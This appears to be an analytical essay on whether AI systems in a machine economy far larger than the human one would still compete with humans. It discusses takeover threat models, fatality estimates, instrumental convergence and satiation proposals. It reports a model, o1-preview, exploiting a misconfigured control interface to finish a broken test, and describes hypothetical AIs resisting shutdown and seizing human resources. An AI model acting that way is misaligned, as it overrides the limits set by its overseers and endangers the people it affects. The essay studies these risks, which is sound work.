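# Whether an AI economy far larger than the human one would still treat humans as competitors

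## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots may one day produce far more than people do. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about how such systems would then treat humans. One of the more hopeful views is that AI systems would compete with humans while the two are of similar strength, but would stop once the AI economy had grown far larger than the human one, much as a supermarket chain ignores a lemonade stand. Critics answer that competition for land, energy or political influence does not fade as one side grows, and that people can be harmed by a system that never treated them as competitors.

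The machine economy means all production by AI systems and robots, whoever owns them. The output ratio is the machine economy's output divided by the human economy's, and "tenfold" means a ratio of 10. Ten is only a round number for illustration, and a reader who finds it too low can use a hundred instead.

### The argument in steps

Written out as premises, the claim looks like this:

1. One party treats another as a rival only if the other can noticeably affect its prospects.
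2. A party with a small share of total output cannot noticeably affect the prospects of the party that produces the rest.
3. A machine economy ten times the size of the human one leaves humans with a small share of total output.
4. So the AI systems in a tenfold machine economy would not treat humans as rivals.

If people produce 1 unit and machines produce 10, people make one eleventh of the total, or about 9%. In general, if machines produce r times as much as people, the human share of output is 1/(1 + r), which is 50% when r is 1, about 1% when r is 100 and about 0.1% when r is 1,000. A smaller share doesn't imply that people have become poorer, because the human economy could produce exactly what it does today while machines add ten times as much.

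If the AI economy were exactly ten times the size of the human one, humans would produce about 9% of total output. Germany produces just over 4% of world output, and other governments still act as if it can affect them. It therefore seems doubtful that humans would be too small to matter at that ratio, and the claim probably needs a much higher one. Even a higher ratio may not be enough, because output measures what a party produces in a year, and a party can also matter because of the land or resources it holds or its legal right to refuse.

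The argument also treats an economy as if it were an agent. An economy cannot regard humans as competitors, though the AI systems within it might. Suppose that twenty AI systems of equal size make up a machine economy ten times the size of the human one. Each system produces half as much as humanity does, so humans taken together are larger than any one of them. But humans do not act as a single agent either, so this comparison has the same problem. The claim is strongest for a single AI, or a bloc of AIs acting together, that controls the whole machine economy. If people owned every robot and no AI pursued goals of its own, the question would hardly arise.

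A machine economy must pass through a ratio of 1 before it reaches 10, and at that point, according to the claim, humans and machines would be rivals. If the ratio doubled every two years, it would take about thirteen years to rise from one tenth to ten. How humans and machines treated each other during those years would affect the terms on which they lived afterwards.

### Competing for sales, for inputs and for influence

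Much of the disagreement comes from the word "rival", which covers several relations that need not go together.

A competitor in sales offers the same things to the same buyers. The videocassette formats VHS and Betamax competed in this way until VHS drove Betamax off the market. *The Limits to AIs* uses that example to extend to markets Gause's law, the ecological principle that two species living off the same resources in the same way cannot coexist for long. For sales, the claim about size does rather well. An AI company that supplied nearly all the world's translations would lose little to the remaining human translators and would have no strong reason to bother about them. The translators would see things differently, since the machine would set the price at which they had to work. Rivalry in sales can run one way, and the claim concerns only the view from the machine side. (Whether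 people could still earn a living by trade is a question about comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up least of other goods to make a given good, even if worse at making everything.)

A competitor for inputs wants the same land, energy, materials or chips as another party. How much it competes depends on how much of those inputs it uses, even if its output is tiny. Suppose the operator of a data centre wants the land under a farm next to a power station. The harvest may be worth a ten-thousandth of what the data centre would produce, so the farm is easy to outbid, but it still occupies land the operator wants. Growth can worsen the conflict. Land on Earth is a fixed input, meaning something production needs whose supply cannot grow much, so a growing machine economy will sooner or later want land that people are using unless it learns to manage with less or finds a substitute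 elsewhere.

A competitor for influence is a party whose say over laws, force or other AI systems limits one's own. Suppose that people make 1% of all output but still run the courts and the police and can cut the power to a data centre. They could be negligible as sellers but still a serious obstacle as lawmakers, and an AI that needed to keep running would have good reason to watch them closely. For influence, the claim holds only if a party's say shrinks along with its share of output, which is an empirical question.

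### Size, difference and distance

People who make this argument on internet forums usually focus more on intelligence than on economic output. They say that machines about as intelligent as people may well compete with people for resources, and may also find them useful because human eyes, ears and brains have evolved over millions of years. They think a machine incomparably more intelligent would be unlikely to want the same resources or obtain them in the same way. It would have no reason to pull down houses for the bricks, since leaving things as they are takes less energy, provided that people are not the main obstacle it faces. An obvious objection is that it is unclear what other resources the machine would use. People already use sunlight, nuclear power and the Earth's heat, and more powerful technology has so far tended to do more damage to its surroundings. Drilling for oil, for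 example, changes a landscape more than gathering firewood. Some who make the argument concede that an early superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, would want electricity from existing power stations, but they expect people to be strong enough at that stage to negotiate.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped invent the long short-term memory network, a design once central to speech recognition and machine translation, has defended a related view for years. In an interview, BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that most beings are interested in those similar to themselves, because these share their goals and are therefore possible collaborators or competitors. Just as politicians pay attention to other politicians and frogs to other frogs, he expects superintelligent AIs to pay attention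 mostly to other superintelligent AIs. He added that people do not kill ants just because people are smarter. Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence* quotes his attempt to calm the entrepreneur Elon Musk with the same argument. It also quotes his corollary that the beings to worry about are those who resemble you and share your goals, because competition with them can lead to war.

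Schmidhuber argues that AIs will ignore humans because humans are different from them, a reason that doesn't depend on the size of either economy. Two economies of equal size would have little to fight over if they needed different things, and a very small economy would be threatened by a very large one that needed the same river valley. The claim about size therefore requires a further assumption, that the goals of AI systems diverge from human goals as the systems grow.

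Schmidhuber assumes this because most resources are far from Earth. In *Falling Walls*, an essay in Scientific American, he pointed out that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitably designed robots, and offers far more resources than the thin layer of life on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. He concluded that most AIs would go to the asteroid belt and beyond, where robot factories would copy themselves. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports that he made the same case at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, and he still holds this view. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, describes the "civilization of machines" that Schmidhuber expects once robots can operate the tools that build more robots. In a July 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), he suggested that its expansion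 might start with Mercury.

Schmidhuber has sometimes gone beyond predicting that AIs would be indifferent to humans. According to the episode summary in Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he argued that superintelligent AI scientists would be fascinated by their own origins and would want to protect life. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, however, he expected this fascination, and so the protection, to last only until the AIs understood life. After that, they would be more interested in their own kind.

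He is more pessimistic about human influence. In the 2026 interview he imagined people who have copied their minds into computers but choose, out of nostalgia, to keep a brain of human size. "Your competitors will be ignoring you," he said, and the much larger minds around them would make nearly all the decisions. In an older email exchange, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he expected users to build AIs with many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones. He also expected the availability of physical resources to help determine which of those AIs multiplied and came to dominate. This is hard to reconcile with the picture of machines that leave Earth alone, because an AI that passed over usable resources would lose ground to one that took them.

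### What an indifferent AI would want

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known members of the opposing camp, which holds that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would very probably wipe out humanity. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, calls a version of this view the conventional wisdom and disputes it.

*Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts an objection that Yudkowsky made to Schmidhuber in person after a talk in 2009. Schmidhuber had proposed giving AIs the single goal of finding simple explanations for what they observe, and expected them to value humans as makers of science and art. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI could get simple explanations thousands or millions of times faster, with no humans involved, by building devices that turn a short "seed" number into complicated-looking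 data and then revealing the seed. The objection is a reason to doubt that curious machines would protect people, but it doesn't address the prediction that they would leave for the asteroids. Assessing that prediction requires a more general account of what AIs would want.

The account starts from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. Such an AI need not hate anybody. The important case for the argument about size is the indifferent AI, a misaligned AI that gives human welfare no weight, for or against. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence does not rule out such indifference. His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal, so an AI could be superb at planning and care only about calculating the digits of pi.

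Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to share them. This makes it possible to predict some of what an AI would do even if its final goal is strange. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits has a reason to prevent people from switching it off or rewriting its goal, because either would stop the calculation. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it calculate more digits. Bostrom also lists better reasoning and better technology as intermediate aims, but resources and security are the ones that matter for rivalry with humans. The pursuit of resources makes humans competitors for inputs, and the pursuit of security makes them competitors for influence. Neither kind of competition has much to do with sales, where the claim about size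 is strongest.

Bostrom also rejected as "entirely unwarranted" an idea close to the claim itself, that a superintelligence with no competitive society around it would settle for modest resources. Extra matter and energy can run more computation, back up what already exists and strengthen defences, even for an agent that cares only about one small region of space. Even an agent with small goals may never reach satiation, the point at which more resources no longer make it better off by its own goals. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could go on spending resources to check that there really were 32. Bostrom's example assumes that the extra checking has no relevant downside for the AI. Taking resources from people who can resist, or who are harder to displace than an asteroid is to mine, might have such a downside. So instrumental convergence gives an indifferent AI a reason to take what humans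 have, but doesn't settle whether that reason outweighs the reasons against.

He agreed with Schmidhuber that expansion into space would come to need few resources, since one self-copying probe could start the process. But he pictured a sphere growing in all directions from the planet where the AI began, so distant resources would add to nearby ones rather than replace them. An AI might still leave Earth to its inhabitants if they use little compared with everything else, but that depends on quantities and tradeoffs that the premises do not specify.

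### Being ignored and being safe

Bostrom wrote in a footnote that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". The argument about size concerns only whether humans are threats. If it succeeds, it shows that AI systems would not see humans as rivals, but it does not follow that humans would be safe.

Danger doesn't follow from rivalry either. In *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez supposes that an AI comes to view humans as competitors, and asks what it would do about them. Greater capability would make it easier to eliminate humans, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them, so capability alone doesn't determine which the AI would choose. He compares this to divers who could kill whole schools of jellyfish at once but might still prefer to deal with the occasional one they met. This seems right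 as far as it goes, but the argument depends on how easy each option is compared with the others, and he doesn't estimate that.

An AI can also kill people without thinking of them as opponents. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* expects that industrial growth at the greatest possible speed would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally. In this scenario, the deaths come from waste heat or an altered climate. Concluding that humans are safe because they are not rivals therefore requires a further premise, which could be that the AI's other activities happen to spare what people need to live, that it gives human welfare some weight of its own, or that somebody can make it hold back. A high output ratio doesn't establish any of these. It may even weaken the last, because being able to affect the AI's prospects would give humans something to bargain with, and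 the claim assumes they no longer can.

It also matters whether the claim is that individual humans would be safe or only humanity as a whole. Brennan-Marquez grants that avoidance can be very destructive, but notes that people kill a great many mosquitoes without coming close to a catastrophe for mosquitoes as a class. Schmidhuber's ants are doing well in the same sense, because there are plenty of them even though nobody checks for nests before building a house.

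## What it would cost to leave people their resources

An indifferent AI has a reason to take what people have, but that reason could be strong or negligible, depending on how much the AI would gain. Much of the argument about size is therefore about quantities. The two camps agree on more of these than one might expect. They disagree mainly about whether people would be safe if leaving them their resources meant only a very small loss for the AI.

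### Sunlight for Earth

A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures nearly all its light. If an AI built one around the Sun, Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap. Yudkowsky calculates the size of that gap in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of area πR², where R is Earth's radius. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance to the Sun. The fraction that hits Earth is therefore (R/2d)². With a radius of 6.4 million metres and a distance of 150 billion metres, the fraction is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

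Yudkowsky argues against people who want to build AI as fast as possible and who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He assumes a much larger gap than a tenfold economy, giving the AI two billion times the energy that reaches Earth. He compares Earth's share to $77 of the $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault wouldn't notice the loss of $77, but he still won't send it to you. In the same way, an AI that could easily leave Earth its energy wouldn't thereby have a motive to do so.

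Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent $77 on one goal after another, he would run out of money before reaching three billion goals, and there are far more possible goals than that. Yudkowsky also thinks people could not trade their work for the sunlight, because Ricardo's law of comparative advantage doesn't make that work worth more to the AI than the light.

The analogy's weak point is that it treats refusing to give as the same thing as taking. Arnault does not give strangers $77, but he does not steal it from them either, and an AI that used people's sunlight would be taking something they already have. The law, his reputation and his conscience all make stealing different from refusing to give. An indifferent AI would have no conscience, and whether it would face anything like law or reputation depends on how much influence people keep. So the analogy fits the case Yudkowsky has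 in mind, an AI that controls everything and answers to nobody, better than it fits a machine economy that still has to deal with people.

He also argues that his opponents' argument hardly depends on the size of the solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all human bodies together need about 800 gigawatts, which is around five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could do it without the rest of the solar system. This seems too quick, because the size of the sacrifice matters when the motive is weak. Somebody who cares very slightly about a stranger might give up a dollar but not a house. The more resources an AI can get from the rest of the solar system, the smaller the share it would give up by keeping people alive.

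### Soares and Christiano on the price of killing everyone

Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI could have reason to consume the biosphere even though there is far more energy elsewhere. The AI could mine asteroids and use the Sun's energy as well, so the biosphere would be worth taking if it held more energy than the AI would use to collect it. Any surplus would speed up the AI's thinking, engineering or space probes, and slightly faster probes would reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. Soares adds that people would die even if the AI left the biosphere alone but enclosed the Sun.

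He recalled, warning that he had not checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. If every square metre of the planet held that much energy, the total would equal what the Sun gives off in less than half a thousandth of a second. Soares's point still holds, because an agent with no other preference will take half a millisecond of the Sun's output over nothing. But the gain is so small that even a very weak preference for leaving the biosphere alone would outweigh it.

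Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. The largest part of that gain would come from speed rather than from the biosphere or the Dyson sphere, because growing slowly enough to keep the human habitat intact might delay an AI by "more like a month than a year". He considered the energy in living things negligible next to this delay. He also thought a powerful AI could keep people from causing it serious trouble using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards for each human would need few resources compared with the human's food.

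A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year. Humanity spends far more than that on preserving nature, on helping people whom the givers will never meet, and on honouring gods that most people do not believe in. Christiano argued that if sparing people would take so small a share of an AI's resources, even a faint preference for human survival or for human extinction would outweigh the gain from taking what people have. He therefore thought that Soares should be arguing about whether an AI would care at all, and he put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at nearer 50% than 99%.

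In his answer, Soares conceded it was moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but he expected it to satisfy this preference with an improved imitation. He compared this to people deciding to preserve the natural environment and then altering it to end the suffering of wild animals. From the animals' point of view, what remained might not be their world. He also repeated that his post was only about an AI that did not care about humans at all.

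By the end of the exchange, the two nearly agreed on how much an AI would give up by leaving people their resources. Both accepted that an AI with no concern for people and nothing to restrain it would probably kill them, however rich it was, and that a small concern of the right kind might be enough to stop it. They still disagreed about the psychology of AI systems, which a larger machine economy does not resolve. Yudkowsky's picture of money thrown at one goal after another seems a poor model of that psychology. Developers train AI systems on human writing and human judgements, so humans are not a random item on a list of billions of possible concerns. It would be odd if such a system's goals had nothing to do with humans, though people might not like what those goals were.

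### The tenfold case worked through

Christiano's figure of a billionth applies to a civilisation spreading across galaxies. To estimate what machines would gain by seizing human resources if their economy were only 10 times larger, suppose again that people produce 1 unit a year and machines produce 10. Assume also that human land, energy and equipment would be exactly as productive if machines used them, that people's share of resources matches their share of output, and that machines could take those resources without spending or destroying anything.

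Machine output then rises from 10 to 11. Ordinary growth would have brought the same increase a little later, so we can measure the benefit of the seizure by the time it saves. If machine output doubles every year, growing from 10 to 11 takes log₂(1.1) ≈ 0.14 years, or about 50 days. In general, if machine output is r times human output and has a doubling time of T, the seizure saves T × log₂(1 + 1/r), which is close to 1.44 × T/r when r is large.

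| Output ratio | Gain in machine output | Time saved if output doubles every year | Time saved if output doubles every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 year | 20 years |
| 10 | 10% | 50 days | 2 years 9 months |
| 100 | 1% | 5 days | 15 weeks |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 13 hours | 10 days |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 45 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 1 billion | 0.0000001% | 0.05 seconds | 1 second |

If the AI economy were ten times the size of the human one, taking people's resources would expand it by about 10%, which is too large a gain to overlook. At a ratio of 1,000, the gain would equal half a day of very rapid growth, which is small but not obviously too small to be worth the effort. The loss from leaving people alone becomes negligible, in Christiano's sense, only at ratios of millions or more.

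Going from a ratio of ten to a ratio of a million would also require the machine economy to double nearly 17 times, and it might reach Earth's physical limits first. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the sunlight reaching Earth is less than 10,000 times that. A machine economy that ran on Earth's sunlight could reach a ratio of a million only by getting far more output from each unit of energy than people do. Other energy sources could take it further, but their waste heat would warm the planet. The machine economy would therefore probably spend a long time on Earth at ratios where human resources are still worth having.

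The gain from seizing human resources depends heavily on the assumptions. If machines got ten times as much out of human land and equipment as people do, seizing them in the tenfold case would double machine output and save a year instead of 50 days. People might also hold a much larger share of resources than of output, because they start out with nearly all the farmland, cities, mines and power lines. Resistance, damage from the fighting and the loss of whatever people had been supplying would reduce the gain.

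Keeping people alive would take fewer resources than leaving them everything they own. Human bodies need 800 gigawatts, which would be about 0.4% of the energy supply of a machine economy that used ten times as much energy as people do now. If that economy doubled every year, it would grow by 0.4% in about two days. The true share needed to keep people alive would be higher, because growing food takes land and far more energy from sunlight than the food contains. Even so, an AI could find it worthwhile to take most of what people have but not to let them starve.

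Christiano's delay of about a month is nearly as long as the 50 days in the table, but he puts the loss at a billionth and the table puts it at a tenth. The figures differ because the table gives the gain as a share of what the machines have now, and Christiano gives it as a share of everything they will ever have. The expansion of the universe takes billions of years to carry galaxies out of reach, so a year's delay loses something like one part in several billion of what an AI could eventually collect, and a month's delay loses less. On that measure, even a seizure at a ratio of 10 is worth almost nothing, but this is because the AI is patient and has little to do with the size of its economy.

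Economists measure patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives how much a gain in the next period is worth relative to the same gain now. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 per year would lose 1.4% of everything it values from a 50-day delay, more than ten million times Christiano's figure of one billionth. Even with a discount factor of 0.9999, it would lose about eight parts in a million from a month's delay. So an output ratio of 10 isn't enough by itself to make the loss negligible. That takes either an enormous ratio or an AI that is almost perfectly patient and has ambitions far beyond the solar system.

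### From small costs to estimates of deaths

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to turn considerations like these into probabilities in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Assuming that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, Greenblatt estimates that about half of everyone alive would die, in expectation, with roughly a 25% chance of literal extinction.

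His view of how much the AIs would give up is close to Christiano's. Keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and he puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital copies might take a trillionth. Preserving Earth as it is would take more than keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boiled. He gives these figures as guesses, without deriving them.

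Greenblatt's estimate of deaths starts with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everybody if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. He puts the chance of at least a small motive at 85%. It might come from the AIs' own preferences, or from other civilisations that would one day reward them for sparing humanity. He allows a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough to save people. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that people survive the expansion. He raises this slightly, since some AIs might have a strong motive and others might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

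He adds to this a 4% chance of extinction because AIs actively want people dead, and a 5% chance during the takeover, when killing might be the easiest way to win. The sum is close to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, mostly during the takeover, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

A small motive to spare humans might fail for several reasons. An AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, and the discount factors above show that very little impatience is enough. Several AIs might be racing each other and unable to accept any delay. Or an AI might never get around to acting on the motive. People and organisations almost never act on very minor wishes unrelated to their main business, even when doing so would take very few resources, because just thinking about them takes more effort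 than they are worth. Greenblatt thinks this kind of neglect is unlikely for an AI in the middle of a vast industrial expansion, but it is a real difficulty for anyone relying on a trillionth of an AI's concern to keep humans alive.

The estimate that people would survive industrial expansion depends almost entirely on Greenblatt's 85% chance that AIs would care about humans "even a little bit." A commenter who accepted the structure of the argument put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%, mainly because he expected a trained concern for humans to come out distorted. With his figure in place of Greenblatt's, the chance of survival falls from about 70% to about 10%. None of these numbers is very firm. Someone who posted rough estimates under *But why would the AI kill us?* first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover kills more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to perhaps 20%.

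In 2026, John Clark Levin objected to both the level of Greenblatt's estimate and the way it distributed probability across death tolls. He expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or practically everyone. Without assuming a takeover, he gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of the population, 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%, and 29% that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. If a takeover has happened, he expects about 89% of people to die. That figure follows if the last two outcomes count as takeovers and the middle one kills half the population on average.

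Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. For billions to die as a by-product of industry, an AI would have to care enough about humans to take power without killing them, but too little to avoid boiling their oceans afterwards. People who saw that coming would resist, and they would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. Levin also thinks that societies hold up under attack until their hospitals, power grids and supply chains fail, and then collapse all at once. Finally, he doubts that a rogue AI would measure its losses in galaxies, because current AI systems that defy people often seem confused or deluded when they do.

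The point about resistance is a good one. Greenblatt assumes that keeping people alive would only delay an AI briefly, but if wrecking their habitat provokes a war, the AI must spend resources on either protecting the habitat or winning the war. Levin's supporting analogy is weaker. He notes that most airliner accidents kill nobody and that about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, with few in between. But plagues, famines and wars have often killed a tenth or a third of a population, and it is not clear why an AI takeover should resemble a plane crash more than a plague. If his objection from irrationality is correct, it weakens every calculation in this area, including the reassuring ones.

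### Could an AI have enough?

All of these calculations assume that an AI always wants more. If a modest amount satisfied it, it would have no reason to take what people have, and the output ratio would hardly matter. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks this could happen. His *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025) explains why he was not very afraid that a superintelligence would destroy humanity, and Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* quotes his main argument.

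Economists usually assume "local nonsatiation", roughly that a little more of something can always make a consumer better off. Smith argues that this fails for an AI able to rewrite its own utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes. Such an AI could satiate itself and would then have no use for unlimited water, energy or land. He suggests deliberately giving fairly smart AIs this ability, so that they could turn into "a harmless stoner" instead of pursuing things in the outside world. As evidence, he points to rich societies, where the consumption of goods has levelled off and spending has shifted to services.

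An AI has to judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now, so Bostrom's digit-calculating AI would leave its goals alone. Smith's suggestion works best for an AI that wants only its own satisfaction or a high score. Even that AI, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, could always use more resources to make sure nobody took away what it had. The evidence from rich societies is also mixed. Consumption of goods per person has stopped growing in some of them, but humanity as a whole keeps using more energy.

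Yudkowsky had already made a different objection, that developers would not be satisfied even if the AI were. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would carry on. Similarly, some people retire after their first million, but others, like Elon Musk, keep going. It only takes one AI system that keeps going, and the market selects for such systems.

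Yudkowsky thinks training pushes in the same direction. His example is o1-preview, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 on a hacking exercise whose target program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the computer running the test, and used it to launch a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer. OpenAI had trained it to answer hard questions by noticing errors and trying other approaches, not to break out of exercises. Yudkowsky sees this kind of persistence as part of what makes a system good at hard problems. He compares it to a chess program, which fights for every pawn without caring about pawns. A program that let its opponent have a pawn when it was already winning would be no simpler to build.

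An agent that only needs to do well enough might meet its target by building a second agent that wants as much as possible. And if an AI's goals have a hundred parts, every part has to be satiable, because a single part that always benefits from more energy is enough to make the AI want the whole Sun.

The argument from selection is the most convincing of these because it needs no theory of what goes on inside an AI, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky draws. Companies select for systems that work hard on the tasks customers pay for, and a system can work tirelessly on a task without wanting anything more once it is done. The o1-preview episode shows persistence within a task, but it doesn't show whether training also produces open-ended wants.

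*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) suggests that many of the unintended wants that training produces, such as a wish for a high score from a grader, may take few resources to satisfy. Developers could find out what an AI wants by offering it choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. They could then give the AI nearly all of what it wants as long as they did not catch it undermining their control. The proposal compares these wants to human hunger, which nobody intended and which causes little trouble in people who have enough to eat.

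Under such an arrangement, an AI whose wants all took few resources to satisfy would try to take over only if it rated its chance of success above roughly 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep satisfying them. If it were 90% confident in the developers, it would need to be about 89% sure of winning. A weak AI is unlikely to be that sure, but an AI that controls a machine economy thousands of times as large as the human one could easily be. According to the proposal, satiation does not scale to AIs vastly more powerful than humanity. This is almost the reverse of the claim about size, because buying an AI's goodwill works while the two sides are of roughly similar strength and becomes less reliable as the machines grow more powerful.

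The proposal lists other drawbacks. A satisfied AI may not try as hard, which would tempt developers to withhold what satisfies it. And if 10% of an AI's motivation is a long-term desire for power and the rest is a desire for high scores, satisfying the desire for scores may leave the desire for power to determine what the AI does.

Smith has become more worried since 2025, though not about resources. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, written in early 2026, his greatest worry was terrorists using AI to design viruses. He thought an AI that removed humanity to make room for data centres was worth worrying about but "not immediate", because it would first need control of mining, chip-making and robot manufacturing. He expected that by then it would understand that peaceful coexistence was the better bet, since smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. His hope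 depends on intelligence making an AI's goals more peaceful, which Bostrom denies in his orthogonality thesis.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Even a machine economy with modest demands could come into conflict with people over things that nobody can make more of. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, and that scarcity in this sense will never disappear. It predicts that AI will bring much greater abundance, but that physical space on Earth, because it is a fixed input, will become more valuable as the economy grows.

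Jens Jørund Tyssedal, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* (accepted by the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, with an abstract on PhilPeople) that AI cannot end scarcity and that earlier visions of abundance were wrong for the same reasons. He draws on the economist Fred Hirsch's idea of "positional goods", which Tyssedal takes to be goods whose supply is fixed or nearly so. His examples include pristine nature, housing in cities, attractive jobs and high status. Making a society richer gives people more money to bid against each other for these goods but does not produce more of them. Conflicts of interest would therefore survive in a society with powerful AI, along with the temptation to misuse it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), cite his paper as a contrary view when they mention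 the hope that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict.

Tyssedal is writing about conflicts among people, and not all of his examples apply to machines. An AI has no obvious use for a flat in central Paris or an attractive job, but it might well want level land beside a power station or a river to cool its computers, which are also in short supply. The calculation in the table does not work for such goods, because it is valid only if the machine economy can replace human resources by growing. If people hold half of the suitable land, they still hold half when the output ratio goes from 10 to 1,000, and each hectare is by then worth more to the machines.

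To get around this, Smith also proposes speeding up the development of outer space so that AI systems can grow there. He notes that Musk and Jeff Bezos are already trying to put data centres in orbit. People could encourage this while they still have a say, by making orbit cheaper or land on Earth more expensive for data centre builders, instead of hoping that machines will leave of their own accord.

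It would also postpone the conflict over sunlight for a very long time. Collectors that caught just 1% of the Sun's output would supply nearly 200 billion times as much energy as humanity uses, and with so much light left to collect, the machines would give up almost nothing by keeping them out of Earth's way. Leaving the gap in Yudkowsky's shell would mean giving up much energy only when the shell was nearly complete. Land, power stations and materials on Earth are a more pressing problem, because the machines would need them to build the first rockets and collectors, when the machine economy might be only ten times the size of the human one rather than a million times.

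## Economic models of trade, wages and land

AI systems that needed land or power stations on Earth could buy them from people instead of taking them, and could also pay people to work. Economists have studied trade between unequal partners for two centuries, and some of their findings are encouraging for the weaker partner. But they are much more encouraging for people who own land or capital than for people who live on their wages.

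### Trade between unequal countries

In 1817 the British economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky explains this result with two imaginary countries that make hotdogs and buns, but he thinks people often apply it too broadly.

| Country | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
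| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Suppose each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make them and Sylvania needs 50. If they trade, Freedonia can make 60 buns and 15 hotdogs in 25 hours while Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Both end up with 30 of each, and Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

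This works because the two countries give up different amounts of one good to make the other. Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Economists call this the opportunity cost. Sylvania's is lower, so it has a comparative advantage in hotdogs even though Freedonia makes them faster. Trading at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog leaves both countries better off.

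If Freedonia became a hundred times faster at making both goods, it would still give up 2.25 buns for each hotdog, and trade at the same prices would still benefit both sides. So people who cite Ricardo are right that both sides can gain from trade however much more one of them produces.

Size affects who gets the gains. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo points out in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that a large country trading with a small one usually goes on making both goods, and its own costs then set the price. If Freedonia wants far more hotdogs than Sylvania can supply, it has to make most of them itself at 2.25 buns each, and competing Freedonian buyers will bid Sylvanian hotdogs up to that price, so Sylvania gets the whole gain. A single Freedonian buyer could hold the price just above 1.5 buns and keep nearly all of the gain, but the gain would be small. Sylvania's 50 hours of work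 would save Freedonia at most 10 hours, or 6 minutes if Freedonia were a hundred times faster. A machine economy far larger than the human one might therefore pay people well, but it would lose little if the trade stopped.

Ricardo's law also doesn't show that people could live on what they earned. An hour of Sylvanian work buys at most 2.25 buns. If a worker needs the equivalent of three buns for each hour worked, Sylvanians will starve even though everyone gains from the trade. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the same point about AI, that people could keep a comparative advantage in a handful of tasks while earning a fraction of their current wages.

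Trade can't leave Sylvania worse off than before as long as it still has its fields and bakeries, because it can go back to supporting itself. Somebody who rents a flat and buys food in a shop has nothing similar to fall back on, and could be worse off than before the machines arrived if machine buyers have pushed up the rent.

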